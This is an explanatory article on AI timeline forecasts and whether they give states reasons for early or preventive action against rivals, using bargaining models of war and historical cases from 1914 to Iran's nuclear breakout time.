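# AI timelines and the pressure to act early

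## What acting early means, and where a date comes in

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters give them as a single year or as probabilities spread over many years, and they disagree a good deal. Some people who make or read these forecasts expect advanced AI to shift power between states, especially the United States and China, or between the companies that build it. A government or company that shares this expectation may want to act before the forecast date by moving faster than its rival, cutting off the rival's supplies, or stealing or sabotaging its work.

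A recent example is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a prominent Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks, would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He makes nine recommendations to US policymakers. Several are mild, such as opening diplomatic channels with China on AI, but one is to run a scenario exercise that tests when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

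The press took this as a call to bomb data centres. Both Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* also told readers that Stokes thinks AGI is inevitable. But in his own summary, he declines to judge whether or when AGI will come, and stipulates a world in which it is imminent or already exists. There is precedent for broadly similar exercises. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on "Day After AGI", a series run by the research organisation RAND in which a mock National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis.

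Still, an exercise about when to intervene needs a timeline, and Stokes does not supply one. Others do, including Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has published two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects "transformative AI systems" to have arrived, as part of an argument for tight limits on China's access to advanced chips. The argument pairs a date with an early action, which raises the question of whether the date gives anyone a reason for the action.

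### Frontier AI, AGI and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so a model that leads one year may be ordinary the next. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models by training them on huge amounts of data in data centres full of specialised chips. People in the field call the computing power this takes "compute".

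AGI is harder to define. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define it, then identifies what most of the definitions share: a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, also requires in his chapter that the system can improve itself without human help, and he does not expect AGI before the 2030s. In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. The two may disagree about the pace of progress, but they are also forecasting different capabilities.

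A threshold is a stated level of capability whose crossing supposedly changes what is safe, allowed or strategically possible. It need not be AGI. In a paper on international security, OpenAI writes of "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" and gives the example of submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because the enemy cannot find them. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, navies would have sensors by 2040 that planners had not expected until much later. If those sensors could reliably find the submarines, the deterrent would stop working. The danger would arrive with the sensors, up to a decade after the advance in AI, and would depend little on whether that AI counted as "general".

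### Early, preventive and pre-emptive action

Early action is any step someone takes now because they expect a rival or a technology to be more dangerous later. It ranges from export controls to war. Preventive action is early action against a rival that someone expects to grow stronger but that is not about to attack. Pre-emptive action, in the strict sense, means striking first in the belief that the rival is about to attack.

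The difference between pre-emptive and preventive attack is old and fairly settled among scholars. RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a study for the US Air Force, sets it out. A state pre-empts to strike first rather than second, and attacks preventively to fight now rather than later, usually because it thinks the military balance is moving against it. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility is a classic preventive attack. Under international law, truly pre-emptive attacks count as self-defence, but preventive ones usually do not.

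The two also require different knowledge. A government facing an imminent attack has to assess forces that already exist and guess whether the enemy means to use them, so it needs intelligence more than forecasts. A government considering preventive action has to estimate forces that do not exist yet, so it relies almost entirely on forecasts, including of when those forces will exist. RAND warns that such estimates involve a great deal of uncertainty.

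Everyday usage blurs the line between preemption and prevention. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes on threats "before they are fully formed", and the US and British governments defended the invasion of Iraq in those terms, although RAND classes it as preventive. Writers on AI also use the word loosely. A commentary by CNAS (2025) mentions proposals for "military preemption" to make sure that nobody can build AGI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* uses "preemptive action" in describing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance and that this prospect deters such bids. In *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an angry reply to Stokes, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times accuses CNAS of floating a "preemptive strike". The rival is not about to attack in any of these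 cases, so the actions are preventive. Calling them preemptive, whatever the writer intends, suggests a legal standing that they would probably lack.

Mueller loosens the definition of preventive attack for AI to include any use of force or "associated means", such as cyberattacks, that goes beyond the tools of normal peaceful competition. Early action is broader still, because it also includes those peaceful tools.

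In American law, "preemption" also means federal law overriding state law. The dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws is about preemption in this sense, which is unrelated to acting before a rival does. The historian Niall Ferguson notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the US government has resisted state initiatives on AI and left the matter to Congress.

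### From a forecast to a reason

A forecast on its own moves nobody. Before a date can give a leader a reason to act early, five things have to hold:

1. Someone forecasts a date for a dangerous capability. If nobody can, the leader has no deadline to beat.
2. The leader believes the forecast. A date that the leader dismisses changes nothing, however sound the method behind it.
3. The leader expects a lasting loss after the date. If the side that comes second can catch up within months, waiting costs little.
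4. An action now could avert the loss. If the rival would soon recover or get there by another route, the action buys nothing.
5. The action costs less than the loss. A strike that set off a nuclear war would fail this test against almost any loss that it could prevent.

Mueller argues that a decision to attack depends more on what leaders expect than on the actual rate of progress towards AGI or the real consequences of reaching it. A leader can therefore act on a date that is wrong. The two sides also don't have to believe the same thing. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. Mueller raises the possibility that China's leaders would be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. Leaders who thought that way could accept an American forecast and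 still see no reason to interfere.

Most of the dispute is about the expected loss. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", and the argument needs both adjectives. Enthusiasts credit AGI with four powers that might produce such an advantage:

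- military and cyber weapons that other states cannot stop
- defences that hold even against a large nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- the means to manipulate a rival's political system

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, rejects the nuclear part of this. He thinks AGI will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect shield against one. Stokes argues more modestly that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, goes further and denies that any single AI threshold confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It puts China's lag behind the best American models at two to three months. If that is right and the gap stays small, the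 advantage would not be "enduring".

The case for intervening against a rival's AI project depends on progress being slow enough to leave time to act but fast enough to threaten a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the case in which the United States approaches artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. If the final stage of development takes months to years, China probably has time to notice and respond, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise it. If that stage takes longer, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, which would remove much of China's reason to intervene.

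The downsides of acting early, like the gains, are a matter of perception. RAND has built a mathematical model of the AGI race in which each side decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. Those risks include an AGI that nobody controls, non-experts using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and a war between great powers. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI are very cheap to try. An invasion is expensive even when it succeeds, but a cyberattack may cost so little that a small chance of success is enough to tempt someone. The attacker's main losses, if any, would come from retaliation.

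### The ladder of early actions

The same date can therefore justify one action and not another. The main options, in rough order of severity, are hardening one's own defences, speeding up, export controls, espionage, sabotage and strikes.

Hardening does not directly threaten anyone. Frelinger and Mueller propose it in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it and an attack would do less to stop its progress. This can mean hiding facilities, guarding them, or building spares. Mueller points out that the right protection depends on the target, since protecting a building from a missile is very different from protecting an engineer from bribery or assassination. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the need for hardening to grow if a large share of the economy comes to depend on a few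 dozen giant data centres. But the defender has to pay in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

Companies as well as states can speed up. Doing so does no direct damage to a rival, but Brundage argues that racing makes everyone cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, takes nearly the opposite view. She sees the main danger in the long, murky period before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

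A state uses export controls to hold its rival back. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic considers these controls a great success, while The Cipher Brief says they are becoming less effective.

Espionage closes a gap by copying a rival's technology. It is less destructive than sabotage because it leaves the rival's programme running, but it is covert and hostile in a way that a trade rule is not. Stokes also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

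Sabotage ranges from explosions to subtle tampering that the victim may not notice. Stokes, quoted by Wilkins, thinks that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the model, both countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. This result is weak evidence of how likely sabotage is, because a Prisoner's Dilemma always produces mutual betrayal when the players meet only once.

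Strikes with missiles and bombs are at the top. Stokes, quoted in TechRadar, calls them the "final option" and the one with the most risk of escalation. Data centres are easy to damage, as an attack on 1 March 2026 showed. Brookings recounts that Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Iran was at war at the time, and its state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had hit the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The attack doesn't show whether bombing would stop anyone from building a more capable AI, because Iran was not trying to do that.

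## Why an expected loss of power can make waiting look worse than fighting

A state that expects its rival to grow stronger has a motive to fight while it is still ahead. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up this motive as "better now than later". But many declining states have kept the peace, as Britain did when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. War is expensive, and a government that sees a power shift coming can try to negotiate about it. An expected loss of power therefore explains a war only if something stops the two sides from settling.

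Political scientists study that obstacle with the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation. Fearon set out an influential version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It starts from the question of why leaders who understand the losses a war brings would ever fight one.

### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Fearon imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30, such as $31 and $69, is better for both than fighting.

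The same arithmetic works for states that dispute territory. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B cA and cB, measured as shares of the territory. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. The gap between those limits is cA + cB, so a deal that both states prefer to war exists whenever war costs anything. A weak state may get a poor deal, but it is still better off than if it had fought.

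Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach the deal. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to lie about them. If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

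The second reason is the commitment problem. Both sides would gain from an agreement about the future, but at least one will later have a reason to break it, and no authority can enforce it. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, political scientists have analysed preventive war mostly as a commitment problem for about two decades.

Fearon allowed for a third reason, a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this is also a commitment problem. If A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning the throne in a war, the rivals could draw lots with the same odds instead, but the loser of the draw could still fight. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves the cost of a trial only if the ruling binds both parties.

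### How a power shift can destroy the deal

Suppose A is weak today but will be strong next year. A does not want B to attack in the meantime, so it offers B generous terms forever. But B knows that A will want better terms once it is strong. This year, A can give B everything they are disputing, but it cannot guarantee what it will do later. If B expects to lose enough later, even that offer is too small to prevent an attack.

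Fearon turns this into a formula. A's chance of winning a war rises from p1 to p2 after one period and then stays there. The discount factor, d, measures patience: if d is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now. B attacks in the first period if

d × p2 − p1 > cB × (1 − d)²

The left side is roughly the growth in A's power. The right side is B's cost of war, scaled down because B bears it only once but would suffer the loss of power in every later period. For a very patient state, the cost would hardly matter. Powell raises this difficulty with a related model of Fearon's and prefers to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction of what the two sides are fighting over.

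He then shows that, in general, bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. If both states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the stake, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points in one period to make war certain. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because a loss spread over years may leave room for a deal at every step.

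Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive war. When striking first gives an advantage, a state that keeps negotiating lets its opponent take that advantage. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but each fear being shot in the back. He doubts that this problem alone has started many wars. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first mattered a great deal, but they had already lived in peace with the same weapons.

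Fearon writes that in a preventive war, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. B does not have to expect an attack from A. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Control of the region's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power, even though Iraq was never going to invade the United States. B can have this fear even if it reads A's intentions correctly, so reassurance from A would not remove the problem. Intentions still matter in practice. Levy expects a preventive attack to be more likely when leaders think the rising state will exploit its new strength, for instance because of an old rivalry or a territorial dispute.

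It might help if A gave up some of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well, and Fearon sees this as a way to avoid preventive attacks. B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, A could not extract those terms, and B would have no need to fight now.

Fearon applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could in principle have promised restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger, so there was little point in proposing it. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not conclude that it caused the war by itself.

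Powell adds that peace can be too expensive to defend, which can lead to war regardless of whether or when power is expected to shift. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about deterring the Soviet Union. He thought deterrence would work, but that paying for it indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, a patient state may prefer war if fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on arms to preserve the status quo.

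### An illustration with a known date

A simplified version of these models shows the effect of adding a date. The numbers are invented and do not estimate the real probability of war.

Two sides dispute a stake that is worth 1 a year, every year from now on. One of them is in decline, and its position depends on three quantities:

- d is its discount factor, here 0.9.
- w1 is its value of fighting now, meaning its chance of winning minus the cost of war. A chance of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2 make w1 equal to 0.4. War is then as good as receiving 0.4 of the stake every year for ever.
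- w2 is its value of fighting after the power shift, here 0. It never falls below 0, because the weaker side can always give in and lose the stake.

Suppose both sides know that the shift will come in T years. The most that the rising side can offer is the whole stake until then. After the date it has no reason to concede more than w2. With later years discounted, this peace is worth an average of 1 − d^T × (1 − w2) a year to the declining side. No peace that runs past the date can match fighting now if

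d^T > (1 − w1) / (1 − w2)

With these numbers, the right side of the condition is 0.6, so the condition holds if T is below about 4.85 years. With three years to go, the best possible peace is worth 0.27 a year to the declining side, less than the 0.4 from fighting. With ten years to go, that peace is worth 0.65 a year, so the declining side would rather accept it than fight today.

The declining side need not attack as soon as 4.85 years remain, because in this setup its chance of winning stays the same until the date arrives. If it trusts the date, it can collect its share of the stake for most of that time and attack shortly before the shift. With three years left, taking half the stake for two years and then fighting is worth 0.42, slightly more than fighting at once. Waiting another year is better than fighting at once whenever the declining side's share for that year is larger than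 w1. The rising side has good reason to offer that much, because it wants to reach the date without a war.

So a trusted date can rule out a lasting peace without giving anyone a reason to attack today. A later date only postpones the problem. When only one of the ten years remains, the best offer is worth 0.1, while war is still worth 0.4.

Waiting until the last moment is risky because an attack may take months to prepare, and the rival can use the time to protect itself or to strike first. The predicted date of the loss of power may also be wrong.

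### When nobody knows the date

Now suppose that the date is unknown, but the capability has the same probability, h, of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived yet. This is the annual hazard. The rising side again makes the best offer it can and concedes the whole stake for a year. If the declining side waits, it enjoys that year but runs the risk of falling from w1 to w2. Fighting now beats waiting a year if

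h > (1 − d) × (1 − w1) / (d × (w1 − w2))

The top of the fraction is what the declining side gains from a year of full concessions, and the bottom is what it would lose if the capability arrives. With the same invented numbers, the threshold is 0.06 divided by 0.36, or about 17 per cent. If the hazard stays constant, the threshold is the same for a side that plans to wait indefinitely. A hazard of 17 per cent a year means about a 60 per cent chance that the capability arrives within five years. Real AI forecasts imply a wide range of hazards, depending on the forecaster and the capability.

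If the hazard is below 17 per cent, the rising side can keep the declining side from attacking by conceding part of the stake each year. It has to concede 0.58 of the stake at a hazard of 5 per cent, 0.76 at 10 per cent and 0.94 at 15 per cent. Above 17 per cent, even conceding the whole stake would not prevent an attack.

An uncertain date can be more dangerous than a certain one. A side that knows it will lose power in three years can safely wait for two, but the same wait is risky for a side that sees a one-in-five chance of the loss each year, even though the loss would take five years to arrive on average.

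Patience makes war more likely. If d rises to 0.95, the threshold falls from 17 to about 8 per cent, because the declining side cares more about the long future it expects to lose. If d falls to 0.8, the threshold rises to about 38 per cent. This counts against the idea that far-sighted governments are safer, at least when the danger is a permanent loss of power.

### How the cost of war changes the answer

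The cost of war matters most in the illustration. In the table, the chance of winning stays at 0.6, d at 0.9 and w2 at 0, and only the cost changes.

| Cost of war | w1 | Known date: fighting now beats any lasting peace if the date is closer than | Unknown date: fighting now beats waiting a year if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.58 years | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.85 years | 17% |
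| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.39 years | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.12 years | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 year | no hazard is high enough |
| 0.6 | 0 | no date is close enough | no hazard is high enough |

In the last row, attacking is never better than waiting, because war and the worst outcome of waiting are both worth nothing, and waiting brings some benefit in the meantime. A war that risked a large nuclear exchange would probably be worth nothing or less. If a rival with overwhelming power might destroy the loser, then survival is part of the stake, but a nuclear war puts survival at risk too.

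In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to AGI in three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In terms of the illustration, one possible reason is that a state that already had AGI might expect to win with few losses, which means a high w1. A state trying to stop a monopoly from forming would not have that advantage, and might face a rival that could retaliate.

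### An attack that only delays the rival

This argument assumes that a successful attack permanently prevents the expected loss of power. Often it would not, because the rival may still have the people, money and knowledge to rebuild a destroyed reactor or laboratory.

Suppose the shift is about to happen, and the declining side will get nothing from now on unless it attacks. If d is 0.9, holding the stake forever is worth ten times its yearly value in today's terms, so a 0.6 chance of holding it is worth 6. Subtracting losses from war of 2 in the same units leaves a gain of 4.

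If the rival recovers after one year, a successful attack brings only one year's stake. The expected benefit falls from 6 to 0.6, which leaves a net loss of 1.4. If the rival takes two years to recover, the expected benefit is 1.14 and the net loss is 0.86. At this cost, the delay has to last almost four years before attacking is better than doing nothing.

An attack that did less harm to the attacker could still be worthwhile. Suppose sabotage had the same chance of success, but the attacker's losses, including any from retaliation, were only half of one year's stake. A one-year delay would be worth slightly more than those losses, and a two-year delay much more. Attacking too early would still be a mistake, because the extra year of safety begins only when the shift would otherwise have happened. If the shift is three years away, a one-year delay is worth about 0.44 of a year's stake today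 rather than 0.6, which is less than the attacker would lose.

Levy reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks leaders considering a limited strike have to ask how the rival would respond, whether the strike would stop the jump in the rival's power, and how soon the rival could rebuild. If the rival could rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk.

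The calculation leaves out what the attacker might do with the time. A year or two could be enough to find an ally, build defences or finish its own version of the technology. The delay would then be worth much more than the extra year of the stake. If the attacker has no such plan, it will face the same choice again when the rival recovers, and will need another attack to delay the rival further.

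### What the model leaves out

Even a correct account of the incentives would not let anyone predict when a particular war will start. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance determines whether war follows. On that view, explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Levy knows of no historical case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war.

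Leaders also weigh gains and losses less evenly than the formulas assume. Levy cites evidence that people take more risks when they face a loss, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. Both tendencies would make an attack more tempting to a declining state. So would a belief that war is coming anyway. The illustration leaves out this belief, and its declining side fears only a bad peace. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* quotes the German chief of staff Moltke, who said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Bismarck had taken the opposite view, comparing preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

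The model treats each state as a single person, which leaves out its internal politics. Powell shows that a government may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in office. Elections can also make a leader less willing to start a war, because the leader would suffer the political damage from the war, while the harm from waiting may fall on a successor. In the illustration, that leader has a low d and attacks only if the hazard is high.

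*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) goes further and claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this is too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which RAND classes as preventive, is an obvious later counterexample.

Usually more than two states are involved. According to Levy, German generals in 1914 expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could not beat Russia and France together. A preventive attack can also weaken the attacker and expose it to a third power, and other governments may punish the attacker even if the attack succeeds. RAND reports that Israel decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt in October 1973 because the political damage would have outweighed considerable military advantages.

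A declining state can also make waiting safer by finding allies or by rebuilding its own economy or armed forces. In his earlier article, Levy suspects that great powers are reluctant to rely on allies for long, because alliances are transient and depend on domestic politics. But even imperfect help can make a large difference. In the illustration, an alliance that raised w2 from 0 to 0.2 would double the hazard needed to justify an attack, from about 17 to 33 per cent.

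## What states did when earlier threats had a date

In the illustration above, the declining side knew when it would lose power, or at least how likely the loss was each year. Real leaders have sometimes had forecasts with such a date. German generals had one before 1914, and intelligence agencies have given several to American and Israeli leaders since 1945. A few of these leaders attacked, but most did not. The accuracy of the forecasts does little to explain who attacked, since one of the least accurate led to an invasion and one of the most accurate did not lead to an attack.

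### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted a "Great Programme" that would have enlarged its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways that would bring the army to the German border faster. German war plans relied on beating France while Russia was still mobilising, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened them.

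In the spring of 1914, Moltke, the German chief of staff, believed that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him this and saying that Germany should bring about a war before then. Jagow said he refused. Germany was at war that August, three years before the deadline, though historians still dispute how much the forecast contributed. Nobody can check whether the forecast was accurate, because the war wrecked the Russian army. By the end of 1917 Russia had gone through two revolutions, and a year later Germany had lost the war.

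German leaders also poorly understood the consequences of an early war. RAND notes that they were desperate to keep Britain out but did not know that the army's mobilisation plan required violating Belgian neutrality, the step most likely to bring Britain in.

### The Soviet bomb

After 1945, American leaders knew that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would end. In July 1949, intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could test a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

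Anyone who wanted to exploit the monopoly had to attack before then, and several generals said so. In 1948, staff and students at the Air War College concluded that the only lasting route to security appeared to be using weapons of mass destruction before the Soviets had their own. But the United States could hardly have carried out such an attack. According to RAND, the country had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. Its bombers could have reached many Soviet targets only on one-way flights, and its planners relied on pre-war maps and captured German information.

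In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three US services estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make Moscow surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. Most opponents of preventive war had no idea that American capabilities were so limited, because the details were secret. Some of the loudest advocates of preventive war were Air Force generals who knew about these limits.

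RAND finds no sign that calls for preventive war increased immediately after the Soviet test. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, set a new date. It treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger because officials expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by then, enough for a devastating surprise attack. The paper called for rapid rearmament and rejected preventive war outright. The Korean War helped bring about that rearmament, and the American stockpile grew from about 250 bombs in 1950 to about 1,000 by the summer of 1953.

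Others used a similar forecast to argue for war. In May 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a paper that proposed considering "deliberately precipitating war" before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. Eisenhower had raised the idea of preventive war more than once, but in January 1955 he approved a policy statement that ruled it out.

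By that year the United States had roughly 2,000 bombs, and estimates of the Soviet arsenal ranged from 190 to 426. The forecast of Soviet strength was therefore about right, but the feared attack never came.

### China's first test

American analysts did better on the date of China's bomb, though their evidence was thin and they were partly lucky. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) recounts that in December 1960 the analysts guessed a first test would most probably come in 1963.

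By July 1963, U.S. analysts had better aerial photographs and had found what they took for a small plutonium reactor at Baotou. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963) shows how they estimated when China could test a device made with its plutonium. They judged that the reactor could not have started up before early 1962. Irradiating the fuel would take a year, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and building a device would take another nine to twelve months. A test was therefore possible in early 1964 at the earliest, and more likely in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese had a normal number of difficulties.

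The analysts thought a uranium bomb would take longer. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou looked too small to make weapon-grade uranium, and only 2 of a probable 38 transformers were in place beside the main building. They expected no weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and probably none until 1968 or 1969. They also warned that China could test a bomb at any time if it had a reactor they had not found.

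China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, within the predicted period, but the bomb used enriched uranium, which startled American intelligence, according to Burr and Richelson. They place China's plutonium reactor at Jiuquan and describe the Baotou site as a nuclear fuel plant. An attack on Baotou alone to cut off the plutonium would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb more seriously than most of his advisers did. One official remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. In July 1963 he asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev had less reason to act because he expected the bomb later. He had already told Harriman that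 it was years away and that he was not particularly worried.

American officials kept planning without him. In December 1963, the Joint Chiefs reported that a conventional air attack was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons for it. Robert Johnson of the State Department argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough militarily to justify the risk of an attack, and that the United States could not be sure of finding every plant.

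In September 1964, with a Chinese nuclear test apparently close, Henry Rowan of the Defense Department proposed bombing China's two main nuclear installations, hoping to set the program back two to five years. Robert Johnson replied that a single attack would not be enough. President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to sound out Moscow again rather than act alone. The Soviet ambassador gave the impression that his government already took the Chinese bomb for granted.

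In the following decades, China built a modest arsenal and did not use it to coerce its neighbours, which supports Robert Johnson's view. Rowan had also warned that the bomb would spread, and the evidence for that is stronger. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and RAND cites reports that China supported Pakistan's nuclear programme.

The Soviet Union later changed its mind about using force, but by then China had had the bomb for five years. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviets seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

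### Osirak and the reactor that was about to start

In 1981 Israel's most urgent deadline was the last date on which it could safely attack Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government expected the reactor to start up in July or September, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over the city. An Iraqi bomb was still years away, but Israel seemed to have only weeks left to destroy the reactor without that risk.

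Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". Many governments condemned the raid because the reactor was officially for peaceful purposes and was under international safeguards.

Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. That programme was badly run, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

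This weakens the claim that the raid simply delayed an Iraqi bomb, though it does not prove that Iraq would not have started a weapons programme if Israel had held back. It also suggests that an attack can make the next date harder to predict. Osirak was a large building in a known place, but when the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, some escaped damage, partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were.

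Israel attacked another unfinished reactor in 2007, at al Kibar in Syria. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the mission would have been easy but that bombing a country without warning would create "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel for the attack.

### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies gave two estimates of when Iraq could have a nuclear bomb. If Iraq got the fissile material from abroad, it could build a weapon within several months to a year. If it had to make its own, it probably couldn't build one until between 2007 and 2009. Most of the agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

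The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. It saw no persuasive evidence that Iraq had a coherent programme, so it declined to predict when Iraq would complete one.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The American-led team that then searched the country reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. The forecast dates were therefore for a programme that did not exist. The invasion led to years of insurgency and civil war, and American troops remained until 2011.

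The forecast of an Iraqi bomb was not the only reason for the invasion. The US government also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, and some officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years. Still, the case shows that a forecast with a precise range of years can keep reaching leaders even when the weapons programme it describes does not exist.

### Iran's breakout time

Governments argued over Iran's nuclear breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to do so. Analysts calculate breakout time from a state's stock of enriched uranium and the number and type of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement kept Iran's breakout time at about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon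 official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

A breakout time of 12 days means that a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within 12 days of deciding to do so. Turning that uranium into a usable weapon would take further months, or more than a year on some estimates. Iran stayed within a few weeks of breakout for over two years without building a bomb.

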